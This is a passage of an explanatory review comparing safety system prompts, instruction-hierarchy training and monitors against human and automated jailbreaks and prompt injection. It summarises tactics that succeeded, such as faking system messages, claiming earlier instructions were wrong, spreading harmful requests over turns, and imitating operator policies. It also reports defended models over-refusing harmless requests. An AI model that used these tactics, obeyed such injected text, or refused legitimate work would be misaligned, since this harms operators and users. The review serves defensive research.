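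The cost estimate assumes an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools and pays only for queries. This attacker screens each candidate on eight requests and fully tests only those that pass. Without the screening, finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in a single domain costs $719 to $954 instead of $102 to $206, excluding biology, where random search found none. The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound for cases with no success. It is the same for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two weaker models in biology, so it reflects the amount of testing more than the strength of any one model.

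The attacks were static by FAR.AI's definition. The expert drew on experience but did not tune attacks to any one model, and the team left out methods that search against a live target because they are expensive. Such methods can be especially effective against the most resistant models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are a real difference from the other two models, but they are not evidence that an adaptive attack would fail. The same caution applies to improvements between versions. Grok 4.5 resisted all the biological attacks that had worked on Grok 4.3, yet it had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains.

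The leaderboard also measures more than trained refusal. Its requests went through the companies' APIs, where filters can block a harmful request or reply, and Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defenses. They describe no safety prompt from a developer or operator. API customers usually write the system prompt themselves, and the techniques in the FAR.AI collection include using it to give the model a persona.

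## Human attackers

People who attack a chatbot by hand can hold a conversation, notice which words set off a refusal, and change their approach, which most attack programs cannot do. In Nasr and colleagues' prompt-injection contest, people as a group succeeded in every scenario, including those where the search program failed. Few tests with human attackers compare a safety prompt with a safety-trained model, and the best-known one that does is from 2022.

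### The 2022 comparison

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to try to make a chatbot behave badly. Each worker chose a topic and held an open conversation, usually of one to four turns. After every message the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, so each message had two chances to draw a bad reply. The worker then rated the whole attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The workers made 38,961 attacks on randomly assigned models, without knowing which model they had.

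There were four kinds of model, each with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters:

- The plain model had one example conversation in its context, to make it behave like a chatbot.
- The prompted model had fourteen examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- The best-of-16 model wrote sixteen replies with the fourteen-example prompt. A preference model, trained on the workers' choices between replies, then selected the two least harmful.
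- The RLHF model started from the prompted model, and reinforcement learning then raised its scores from the same preference model.

Workers reported about the same success against the prompted models as against the plain ones. The preference model also scored the two similarly, and at 52 billion parameters it rated the plain model as slightly less harmful. This surprised the researchers, because the same prompt had reduced toxic output in their earlier tests, especially in large models. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed set of text openings used in those tests was less adversarial than a person in a conversation.

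The best-of-16 models were the hardest to attack at every size, partly because they tended to give evasive answers. By the preference model's scores, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, and the largest matched best-of-16. But the RLHF models had been trained to raise those scores, and the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The RLHF models also had an advantage over the prompted ones, since the preference model had learned from the same crowd's attacks on the 52-billion-parameter prompted model, and nobody had adapted the prompt's fourteen examples to those attacks.

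The workers' ratings are also imprecise. They rated about 35% of attacks as successful. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, agreement among the four raters was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure. About 50 workers produced 80% of the attacks, and some filled in a template repeatedly because the pay was per set of five conversations. The main results held after the researchers controlled for differences between workers and for how harmful their aims were.

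Most attacks were attempts to elicit content involving discrimination, hate speech, violence or bullying. The researchers doubted that crowdworkers could judge whether bomb-making instructions were correct. Anthropic's staff found role-play attacks on the RLHF model that do not appear in the crowdworkers' data.

The comparison is dated in two ways. The 2022 prompt steered a model that had not been trained to follow instructions, whereas an operator today usually adds a system prompt to a model that already has safety training. Developers also now worry less about offensive text and more about weapons and cyberattacks, the subjects of Timm and colleagues' 2026 tests. The finding that a prompt can do well on fixed text and poorly against people has held up better, since adaptive attacks have produced the same pattern many times.

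### Guarding a secret

In two online games, members of the public attacked a model that only its prompt had instructed to guard a secret word or code. Safety training does not teach a model to protect an arbitrary word, so the games test how well a prompt resists attack with little help from trained refusal.

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which each player has a bank account guarded by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The player writes one instruction that goes before a visitor's message and another that goes after it, as in a self-reminder. The model must grant access only to visitors who enter the right code. Other players, who cannot see the instructions, try to get in and steal money. The game produced 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defenses.

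Players chose their own targets, and top-ranked players reused attacks on weak accounts, so the share of attacks that succeeded would be a poor measure of how well a good prompt resists attack. Whether attacks also work on other defenses and models is more informative. Toyer and colleagues paired attacks that players had used on several accounts with randomly chosen defenses, then tried the pairs on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Instant 1.2 and PaLM 2. After a manual check, they had 775 pairs in which the attack gained access without the code on at least two of the three models. Many attacks therefore worked against more than one defense and more than one model.

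The players learned from each other. Most began by asking for access, moved to a role-play attack that had spread through the game, and later adopted a rare token that GPT-3.5 Turbo handled strangely. A prompt that resisted attacks in the first week could fail later even if neither the prompt nor the model had changed.

Gandalf, a game run by the security company Lakera, gives better estimates because the company randomized it. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 279,675 messages that 15,448 players sent in October and early November 2024. Each player tried to extract a password from one of three OpenAI models, over a series of levels with different defenses. The table covers the version in which the model acts as a general assistant. It shows the share of players who got the password on each level, calculated from the published failure rates, with the average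 number of messages those players needed in brackets.

| Defense in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% (1.4) | 89% (1.5) | 89% (1.4) |
| One sentence forbidding disclosure | 79% (4.3) | 62% (7.1) | 80% (4.7) |
| Long instruction with examples | 18% (28.2) | 12% (35.4) | 7% (33.9) |

The long instruction describes tricks players may try and gives examples of questions to answer and to reject. It stopped far more players than the single sentence did, and those who succeeded needed five to seven times as many messages. Players reached it only after beating the single sentence, so they were probably better than average, which makes the improvement more impressive.

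A software error may have inflated the result. For the first three of the trial's five-plus weeks, the long instruction also contained a wrong password, which could have misled players. Pfister and colleagues doubt that it mattered much but did not check. Their footnote about the error concerns only the general assistant. In another version, where the model could talk only about wizards, the long instruction stopped 58% of players on GPT-3.5, 63% on GPT-4o mini and 91% on GPT-4. Players who quit also count as failed attackers, so all these rates overstate how often a persistent person would fail.

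The final level combined the long instruction with a word filter and a second model that checked for leaks. On GPT-4, 22% of those who played it succeeded, compared with 7% for the long instruction alone. The higher rate is probably due to more skilled players, because the final level admitted only those who had already beaten each defense separately.

The long instruction also affected ordinary users. Pfister and colleagues wrote 60 harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as questions about ciphers, spelling and password safety. Of the requests that each model answered with no defense, the long instruction led GPT-3.5 to refuse 20%, GPT-4o mini 12% and GPT-4 3.5%. With the single sentence, the rates were 6%, 0% and 1.8%. The long instruction also shortened replies to ordinary questions, an effect that refusal rates don't measure.

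### How far secrets resemble harmful requests

A password game is easier to score than a jailbreak test because the player either has the password or does not, and no judge has to decide what counts as harm. But guarding a secret differs from refusing a harmful request in ways that affect the success rate.

A password is short, so an attacker can extract it in pieces, in code or through hints, whereas someone who wants instructions for making malware needs a long, correct reply. The password is also in the model's context, so the model can reveal it without being attacked. With the long instruction in place, GPT-4 used the password as an ordinary word in 5% of its replies to harmless questions.

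A safety-trained model will usually recognize a request for malware as harmful even if the system prompt doesn't mention malware, but safety training doesn't teach it to protect a random word. The games therefore probably exaggerate how easily the same people would get harmful content from a safety-trained model with a safety prompt, though neither game tested this.

### The 2025 agent competition

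*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a larger contest, whose targets included harmful content. The company Gray Swan AI ran it for a month in March and April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor. Almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 by attacking 22 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Over 62,000 of their roughly 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about one in 29.

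Each of the 44 scenarios gave the model a job and some simulated tools, and gave the attacker a goal. In the published examples, the rules were in the system prompt. For instance, a model acting as a medical clerk was told never to look up a patient other than the current user. Automated judges decided whether an attack had worked, and participants could appeal to human experts.

The table shows the attack success rate per session, as a percentage. In a direct attack, the participant talks to the model, while an indirect attack is a prompt injection.

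| What the attacker wanted | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8 | 29.8 |
| A goal that conflicts with the rules | 7.0 | – |
| Prohibited content (malicious code, scams, copyrighted text) | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| A prohibited action through a tool | 4.2 | 36.8 |
| All | 5.7 | 27.1 |

Direct attacks seeking prohibited content are the closest match to jailbreaking, and they succeeded in 4.8% of sessions. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 14 independent sessions. Each of the 22 models failed at least once on every behavior that participants tried to elicit.

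If trained refusal gave the models much extra protection against harmful content, attacks for prohibited content should have succeeded clearly less often than attacks on rules that exist only in the prompt. They succeeded less often than attacks for confidential information, but slightly more often than direct attacks for prohibited actions. The categories also used different scenarios, and safety training would discourage some of the prohibited actions anyway. In one scenario, the system prompt told a shopping assistant that its user was 14 years old, and the attacker had to get it to buy a gun. The competition therefore cannot separate the effect of the prompt from that of the training.

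The organizers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models. A single attempt produced violations on 20% to 60% of the behaviors, depending on the model, and ten attempts did so on nearly all behaviors for most models. These rates are much higher than in the live contest because the organizers kept only strong attacks that had already worked. A person with a good collection of attacks could therefore succeed within a few attempts. The collection also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition, so attackers can reuse some attacks on new models.

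### Conversations against trained defenses

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had professional attackers test four defenses that add safety training to Llama 3 8B. RR is the open version of Circuit Breakers, and CYGNET is a commercial model that uses the same idea. Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal states, and DERTA trains it to refuse even after it has begun a harmful reply.

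Each attacker had 30 minutes per behavior and used a chat interface that hid the model's probabilities. If the attempt succeeded only partly or a reviewer rejected it, another attacker started from scratch, with up to three attackers per behavior. An attempt counted as a success only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both approved it. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) as a percentage of 240 HarmBench behaviors. In the second row, a behavior counts as broken if any of six automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR, succeeded.

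| | RR | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human attackers | 51.7 | 75.4 | 87.9 | 70.4 |
| Six automated attacks combined | 8.3 | 10.0 | 68.3 | 0 (reported by its developers) |

The automated attacks had a success rate of 10.0% against LAT and 68.3% against DERTA, but with human attackers the gap was only 12.5 points. CYGNET had a perfect automated score but did worse than RR against people, although its developers ran their automated tests separately and possibly with a different system prompt. A developer who chose between these defenses on automated scores alone could have picked the one that was weaker against people.

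The study has no results for human attacks on Llama 3 without these defenses, so it does not show how much the extra training protected against them. One attacker thought LAT was only marginally harder to break than the normal model, while another found it stronger than most models. The study also did not test a safety prompt, since every model had the same one-line system prompt about being a helpful assistant.

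Several attackers also complained that the defenses made the models worse to use. RR began producing gibberish once certain words came up, even in harmless conversations about medicine, and rarely recovered. One attacker wrote that all the defended models were too safe to be worth using. These comments are informal, and Zou and colleagues had found that Circuit Breakers caused only a fairly small rise in refusals of ordinary requests. But brief exchanges may not reveal how a defense behaves in a long conversation about a sensitive subject.

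Human attackers also did better than automated attacks against *unlearning*, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model's weights. On 43 questions about hazardous biology, their success rate was 25.6 points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined. Humans still succeeded less often than against any of the HarmBench defenses, even though they had no 30-minute limit. Li and colleagues suspect that attackers need subject expertise to recover technical knowledge, and their team mostly lacked that expertise.

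### What people do differently from programs

Several differences may explain the gap between people and programs in Li and colleagues' results. The people could use many turns, while all six programs sent a single message. The people could also choose among three randomness settings, and up to three people tried to elicit each behavior. Li and colleagues warn against reading the figures as a one-to-one comparison.

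The number of turns probably explains much of the gap. More than 91% of the successful HarmBench jailbreaks took more than one turn. Lowet and Kurzeja later found that Crescendo, an automated attack that holds a conversation, succeeded far more often than PAIR, which rewrites a single message, against both the safety prompt and the best trained adapter. People who hold a conversation can probably also get past defenses that stop single-message attacks. Lowet and Kurzeja tested small models, so their results do not show that current flagship models are as easy to break.

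There is less evidence comparing human and automated attacks on safety prompts. Nasr and colleagues compared the two only on prompt injection, and the games tested people against prompts guarding secrets, without an automated attack for comparison. The effort people needed is also hard to compare, because the Gandalf players were members of the public trying to extract one word, while Li and colleagues' professionals were trying to get a full harmful answer. Successful players needed about 30 messages against the long instruction, and the professionals took 13 to 17 minutes on average per successful jailbreak.

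The tactics do seem to differ with the defense. In Tensor Trust and the agent competition, many attacks tried to change which text the model obeyed. Attackers claimed that earlier instructions were mistaken, imitated the format of a system message, pretended that a new session had begun, or wrote text that looked like the model's own reasoning and approved the request. But Nasr and colleagues' attacking program had also imitated system text against trained defenses.

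The professionals who attacked trained models hid what they wanted more often. They spread a request over several turns that each looked harmless, replaced words that set off the defense, or put the request in a story. They also changed tactics from model to model. One attacker relied on a trick against CYGNET, saw that LAT was nearly immune to it, and soon found another that worked.

The rules of the tests may partly explain this contrast. Li and colleagues assumed that attackers could not use the hidden markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. One of their attackers wrote that inserting fake dialogue had worked well against DERTA, and guessed that this was why the team could no longer use the technique.

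## Combining safety prompts with training

An operator who builds on a commercial chat model rarely has to choose between a safety prompt and trained refusal, because the model already refuses many harmful requests when the operator gets it. The practical question is how much protection a prompt adds. The two methods can work together in three ways:

- The operator puts a safety prompt in front of a model that already has trained refusal.
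- The developer trains the model to obey its system prompt when a user's message contradicts it, so that any safety rules in the system prompt carry more weight.
- The operator repeats the rules after the user's message, as a self-reminder does.

In some experiments, the gains from safety prompts and refusal training add up. In others they overlap, so the second defense adds little. In a few, the prompt makes a well-trained model easier to jailbreak.

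### Training on the instruction hierarchy

Special markers in a chat model's input separate the system prompt from the user's messages and from the output of tools. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued that models still gave all this text about the same priority, like an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They used two kinds of training data to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the sources different priorities.

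The first kind of example teaches the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that don't conflict with higher-ranked ones. A language model writes a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and splits it into separate instructions, which the researchers spread across the system prompt and the user's message. The model being trained learns to reply as it would have to the whole request. Without such examples, it could learn to ignore users altogether.

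The second kind contains conflicts, in which a system prompt sets a rule, such as never giving legal advice, and a user message written by a language model tries to get around it. The model in training learns to reply as if it had never seen that message, or to refuse if nothing else is left to answer. For tasks such as translation, Wallace and colleagues generated replies using an extra system prompt to treat any instructions in the text as data. They discarded the replies in which the attack had worked and trained the model on the rest without the extra prompt, which is a form of prompt distillation.

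"The Instruction Hierarchy" compared a GPT-3.5 Turbo trained to prioritize system prompts over conflicting user messages with one that had similar fine-tuning but no hierarchy data. The hierarchy training improved robustness on every main test, by up to 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, even though they were deliberately left out of the training data.

This last result is hard to interpret. As Wallace and colleagues point out, jailbreaks often don't contradict any earlier instruction, because they target refusals the model learned in training. A hierarchy gives the model a reason to resist only if the system prompt contains a rule that the request would break. According to the appendix, the testers put the jailbreaks in the system message, which the hierarchy ranks highest. If so, the model cannot have resisted them by ranking them below something else. It may instead have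 become more likely to refuse text that looks like an attack.

Wallace and colleagues also tried explaining the hierarchy in the system prompt, with a numbered priority for each source. Training worked far better, and adding the explanation to the trained model helped further only in some tests.

### IH-Challenge

Two years later, OpenAI researchers trained a stronger model on the same principle. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, use four levels: system, developer, user and tool. They define the correct behavior with sets of replies. B₀ is the set of all possible replies, and Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions from the i-th source, counting down from the system. Then

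Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for an answer in French. The model can do both, so it should answer in French and keep the PIN secret. If the user demands the PIN, no reply can satisfy both messages, so the formula drops the user's demand. Read literally, the formula would also drop a request for French made in the same message, which is presumably not what an operator wants.

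Guo and colleagues designed their tasks to avoid three problems. A model may break a rule because the task is too hard rather than because it obeyed the wrong source, so they chose easy tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, avoiding banned words or writing valid JSON (a data format). Some tasks combine two to six rules. Language models make mistakes when they judge replies, so a short program does the grading. In one of their examples, a language model judge declared the attacker the winner although the model had followed the system's rule exactly. A model can also earn high rewards by refusing everything, so some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure. The tasks don't include jailbreaks, because a short program can't reliably decide whether a reply is harmful.

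Training GPT-5-Mini on a task works like this:

1. The task supplies a high-priority rule, an empty slot for a lower-priority message, and the grading program.
2. An attacker model without safety guardrails writes a message for the slot, tries it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, sees the grade and revises the message. It repeats this until it stops or uses up its budget.
3. GPT-5-Mini answers the final message several times. The program grades the answers, and reinforcement learning makes the passing ones more likely.

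The attacker model doesn't change, but its messages get harder to resist because it tests them on a model that keeps improving. Guo and colleagues also mixed in ordinary tasks, such as writing, to preserve the model's other abilities.

The trained model, GPT-5-Mini-R, averaged 94.1% over 16 tests of rule-following under conflict or attack, up from 84.1% before training. It improved on tests very different from its training tasks, such as realistic conversations that only a language model can grade. The one clear exception was conflicts between the system and the developer, where the score stayed at 86%.

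### A safety policy for the trained model to follow

The result closest to a combined defense comes from OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult conversations that resemble real ChatGPT use on sensitive subjects. Guo and colleagues put a safety policy for the relevant harm category in the system prompt. They report that unsafe behavior fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, with no loss of helpfulness.

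The 0.7% is for GPT-5-Mini-R with the policy, but the paper doesn't specify whether the 6.6% is for GPT-5-Mini with the same policy or without it. GPT-5-Mini-R with the policy was safer in every category than GPT-5-Mini in either condition, so the training did make a difference. But if the 6.6% is for the model without the policy, part of the drop to 0.7% may come from the policy alone. Another experiment in the same paper gives the trained model an average safety score of 95.7%, which would mean 4.3% of its replies were unsafe. That score may come from a test without the policy, in which case the policy would account for most of the final gain, but the paper doesn't make this clear.

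The Production Benchmarks also consist of sensitive conversations rather than jailbreaks written to defeat a defense, so a rate of 0.7% on them is weak evidence about how a model would respond to a determined attacker.

The training data contained no safety policies, so this gain must come from a more general habit. Plausibly, the policy specifies what to refuse, and the training makes the model hold to the policy when a user pushes back. If so, prompting and training contribute different things, and their gains should largely add up. Operators also don't need to match the prompt to the type of request, which they can't know in advance, because Guo and colleagues got the same improvement with one general policy for all categories.

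### 127 paid attackers

Guo and colleagues also hired 127 people in the United States to attack the models by hand. Each person attacked ten combinations of a model and a type of task, and could revise an attack after seeing it fail. The successful attackers on each combination shared a prize of $30 per person assigned to it, usually $510 for 17 people, so attackers earned the most by succeeding where few others did.

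| Model | Tasks attempted | Tasks broken | Average attempts per task | Attempts per broken task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 36.2% | 32.8 | 91 |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | 265 | 11.7% | 52.4 | 448 |
| GPT-5-Mini-R with output monitor | 268 | 7.1% | 43.1 | 607 |

The last column divides the average number of attempts by the success rate, following the measure in *TRACE*. By that measure, training made an attack take about five times as much effort. The output monitor is a second copy of the model that reads the conversation and the reply and checks whether the reply broke the hierarchy. An attack counted as failed if the monitor flagged it. The monitor's own contribution is uncertain because the difference between 19 and 31 broken tasks could be chance.

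These people attacked the same kinds of rules that the model had trained on, such as guarding a PIN, so their results are closer to those of the Gandalf and Tensor Trust games than to a test of harmful requests. The results show that training can make a system prompt much harder to override by hand, and any safety prompt depends on that resistance.

### Extra prompts on a trained model

Operators often add more than one safeguard, so Guo and colleagues tested five on both models. Two change the prompt. The sandwich defense repeats the higher-ranked instruction after the lower-ranked text, and the other explains the hierarchy in the system prompt. The remaining three use a second copy of the model to check a reply, rewrite it, or pick the best of four replies.

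The sandwich defense and the rewriter improved rule-following on the original GPT-5-Mini but slightly reduced its ability. On GPT-5-Mini-R, the trained model, the gains were small and the losses in ability were larger. Some of the safeguards reduced both rule-following and ability in the trained model.

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, and their figures allow a closer analysis. They collected 1,850 system prompts from public chatbots, wrote user messages that fit or broke the rules in them, and trained several small open models to keep to the rules. They also tried *classifier-free guidance*, which strengthens the system prompt s without training or extra text. The model computes the probability of each next token y with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference:

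score(y) = log p(y | u) + γ · [ log p(y | s, u) − log p(y | u) ]

At γ = 1 this is the ordinary model, and larger values make the system prompt count for more. Averaged over Mu and colleagues' five tests of system-prompt following, Llama 3.1 8B got these scores:

| | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's chat model | 57.2% | 67.7% |
| After further training | 78.7% | 80.7% |

Guidance added less to the trained model partly because training had left fewer failures to fix. But it also removed a smaller share of them, about a tenth compared with about a quarter for the original model. If the two methods had worked independently, guidance would have added about 5 points to the trained model, not 2. Constant shifts in log-odds, as in the earlier theoretical example, would also have produced a larger gain. The two methods seem to fix many of the same failures. The scores with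 guidance use the best setting for each test, so they probably overstate its benefit.

Guo and colleagues don't explain why extra prompts sometimes did harm, but there are at least three possible reasons. First, GPT-5-Mini-R may have already learned what an explanation of the hierarchy contains, while the extra text still takes up attention and can make ordinary replies worse. Second, the attacks that still work after training may be ones that a reminder can't stop. For example, a message that imitates a system instruction may succeed whether the real rule appears once or twice. Third, GPT-5-Mini-R was trained on conversations without these additions, so they may move it further from the inputs it handles best. None of these reasons has been tested separately.

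The result also comes from fixed attacks. The output monitor did little against those, but it helped when Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker specifically against GPT-5-Mini-R. The attacker's success rate rose more slowly during training with the monitor in place. They did not test the sandwich defense or the extra system prompt this way, so these might also help more against an attacker that adapts.

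### A safety prompt that backfired

Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, separated the effects of a safety prompt on actual jailbreaks from those of hierarchy training. Their training set has 7,192 tasks with rules that a program can check, such as writing without capital letters. In half of them, a language model rewrote the user's message so that it conflicts with the system prompt. None of the tasks concerns safety. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason about the conflict before it answers.

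Zheng and colleagues used a general safety prompt from earlier work, which lists things the model doesn't do and then describes it as first and foremost a helpful assistant. A second prompt, the hint, tells the model to reason about how the user's message relates to the system prompt, which takes precedence. The table gives the percentage attack success rate (ASR) per prompt on the harmful part of WildJailbreak, with reasoning switched on.

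| Model | No safety prompt | Safety prompt | Safety prompt and hint | Safety prompt, hint and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 90.0 | 76.3 | 73.3 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 86.7 | 70.5 | 64.1 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 81.6 | 59.4 | 49.6 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 29.7 | 37.3 | 38.2 | 24.0 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 90.7 | 90.2 | 88.1 | 71.1 |

On the three Qwen3 models, the safety prompt, the hint and the training each further lowered the rate of compliance with jailbreaks. The prompt helped larger models more, as did the one-sentence reminder in Wang and colleagues' tests on the same three sizes. With all three measures, the 14B model still complied with almost a third of the jailbreaks.

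On Qwen3.6 35B, a newer and much safer model, the safety prompt raised the ASR from 29.7% to 37.3%. The rates are multiples of 0.05%, which fits a test of 2,000 prompts, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The prompt gives a short list of forbidden subjects and then emphasizes helpfulness, which may have loosened the stricter rules the model learned in training. The share of harmless prompts that the model answered also rose slightly, from 97.6% to 99.6%, as expected if the prompt made it more willing to answer in general. The same prompt cut the ASR on Qwen3 14B by 22 points, so an operator can avoid the problem only by testing the prompt on the model in use.

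The table has no column for the trained models without the safety prompt, so it can't show how much of the final figure comes from the training alone, or whether Qwen3.6 35B would have done even better without the prompt. Zheng and colleagues also say they have not yet tested automated attacks.

When the system prompt and the user disagree about something harmless, the hint alone can be enough. On IHEval, a test of such conflicts, the hint raised Qwen3.6 35B's score from 71.1% to 91.0%, and training added only 1.5 points. The 8B model gained less from the hint, going from 34.8% to 46.5%, and training took it to 63.5%. A strong reasoning model may already be able to rank its instructions and need only a reminder, while a weaker one needs training to do it.

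A similar overlap appeared on tests that OpenAI built from its rules for model behavior. Qwen3 8B complied with the rules 74.3% of the time with neither the hint nor OpenAI's usage policy in the prompt, and 86.6% with both. Hierarchy training raised this to 89.7%, so the prompt additions accounted for about four fifths of the total gain.

### Rules that models still break

These gains start from a low baseline. Mu and colleagues gave five models a system prompt for an adventure game and added between 1 and 20 simple if-then rules. The test included no attacks or conflicting instructions. The models did reasonably well with few rules, but the pass rates of all five approached zero with 20. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may cope with more rules. The public system prompts that Mu and colleagues collected averaged 5.1 rules each.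 Adding safety rules to a long prompt may therefore make a model less likely to follow the existing ones.

Hierarchy training did not make early models safe to rely on either. OpenAI used it on GPT-4o mini, released in 2024. In *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*, the software developer Simon Willison quoted tests by the security researcher Johann Rehberger and reported that the hierarchy had little effect on common prompt injections. Rehberger advised against relying on system instructions alone to protect data or control sensitive tools. Mu and colleagues' fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, later outscored GPT-4o mini on all five of their tests.

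In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (July 2026), Zeng, Lee and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on conflicts between the system prompt and the user, such as which language to reply in. The models mostly followed the user, and followed the system prompt only 4% to 18% of the time. Adding a sentence to the system prompt that said to always follow the rule raised this to between 9% and 32%, and the 70B model gained the most.

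The same models gave more weight to social status. They followed the instruction attributed to a boss, an expert or a majority in 31% to 61% of cases when one user message contained two contradictory instructions. This may explain why so many jailbreaks claim authority, although the test contained no harmful requests.

Zeng and colleagues propose a way to strengthen the system prompt without training. For each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, they estimate how much the system prompt and the user's instruction each contribute to the first word of the reply. Where the instruction contributes more, they scale up the stored values for the system prompt and scale down those for the instruction. This raised the share of replies that followed the system prompt to between 70% and 92%. Using the method requires knowing which parts of the input conflict and having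 access to the model's internal states, so operators who use a model through an API can't apply it.

The problem also affects models newer than these three, which are from 2024. Paid attackers broke 36% of tasks on the original GPT-5-Mini, from 2025. In June 2026, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* reported that the failure to rank instructions had been documented in nearly every kind of product that uses language models. It also noted that no published method had trained models on more than three or four levels of priority, and it proposed a method with five.

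### The cost in refusals and quality

Training a model to resist lower-ranked instructions can also make it reject harmless ones. Wallace and colleagues' model followed ordinary instructions almost as well as the baseline, but it did worse on two tests of over-refusal. One used harmless questions about the system prompt, and the other used harmless requests surrounded by text that looked like a jailbreak.

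Guo and colleagues measured how much their harmless lookalike tasks helped by training a second version without them:

| Training tasks | Rule-following | Harmless lookalikes handled correctly | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 94.1% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 77.3% |
| Without harmless lookalikes | 95.7% | 83.1% | 97.4% | 61.3% |

Leaving out the lookalikes slightly improved the model's scores on both measures of resistance but lowered its helpfulness score by 16 points. A developer who published only the first and third columns could make the worse model appear better.

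After the full version of the training, GPT-5-Mini-R kept its scores in science and mathematics, but its win rate in chat comparisons against OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of how well users like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The paper calls these slight regressions. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), lists the same figures under the heading "No capability regressions". The losses are small compared with the drop in broken tasks, but an operator whose product depends on pleasant conversation might notice them.

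Zheng and colleagues found a much larger loss of helpfulness when they switched off reasoning during training. Their 14B model then complied with only 0.15% of the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak, compared with 31.8% for the version that reasoned. But it also answered only 12.8% of the harmless prompts, compared with 96.4%. It had learned to refuse almost everything, the shortcut that Guo and colleagues designed their tasks to prevent.

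Mu and colleagues' training had uneven effects on usefulness. In their Tensor Trust test, Llama 3.2 3B admitted visitors with the right code 65.7% of the time after the last stage of training, down from 92.0% at the stage before, and Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 84.5% to 49.0%. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had already trained as a chat model, improved from 73.2% to 84.9% over the whole process. A high score against attackers is misleading if the model also rejects half of its legitimate visitors.

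### Dividing the rules between weights and prompt

A developer can divide safety rules between training and the prompt. Si, Sun and colleagues (2026) do this with PACT, a method described in *Beyond Static Alignment*. They train the model to follow a fixed global policy on the gravest risks, such as child abuse and violent extremism, and operators write their own policies in the prompt for everything else. A medical chatbot's policy, for example, could allow frank discussion of drugs.

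The model learns to check a request against the global policy first. If it finds a match, it refuses or redirects the user and ignores the operator's policy. Otherwise it looks up the request's category in the operator's policy, which specifies whether to comply, redirect or refuse. The training data include operator policies that permit something the global policy forbids, paired with refusals.

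Si and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B this way on about 573,000 examples. Most of the prompts came from a separate in-house model that writes risky requests, and the rest came from existing datasets. Qwen3 8B itself generated the risk labels, reasoning and replies for the risky prompts. Three automated judges voted on each reply across five public safety benchmarks, and the average safety score rose from 70.8% to 95.9% with the global policy alone. OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B scored 97.6%. Si and colleagues criticize it for blanket refusals because its replies to the harmful requests in HarmBench and StrongREJECT rated only 0.03 to 0.04 out of 1 for helpfulness. However, a low rating on harmful requests mostly reflects curt refusals and isn't evidence of over-refusal.

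The global policy is described as non-overridable, but it still relies on trained refusal, and the judges found about 4% of the replies unsafe. The design also gives attackers a new target, because the model learns to comply with risky requests in some categories when a policy in its prompt permits them. A user who convincingly imitates such a policy may get the same permission. The operator's part of the system therefore depends on how well the model can tell the operator's text from the user's, which instruction-hierarchy training is meant to improve.
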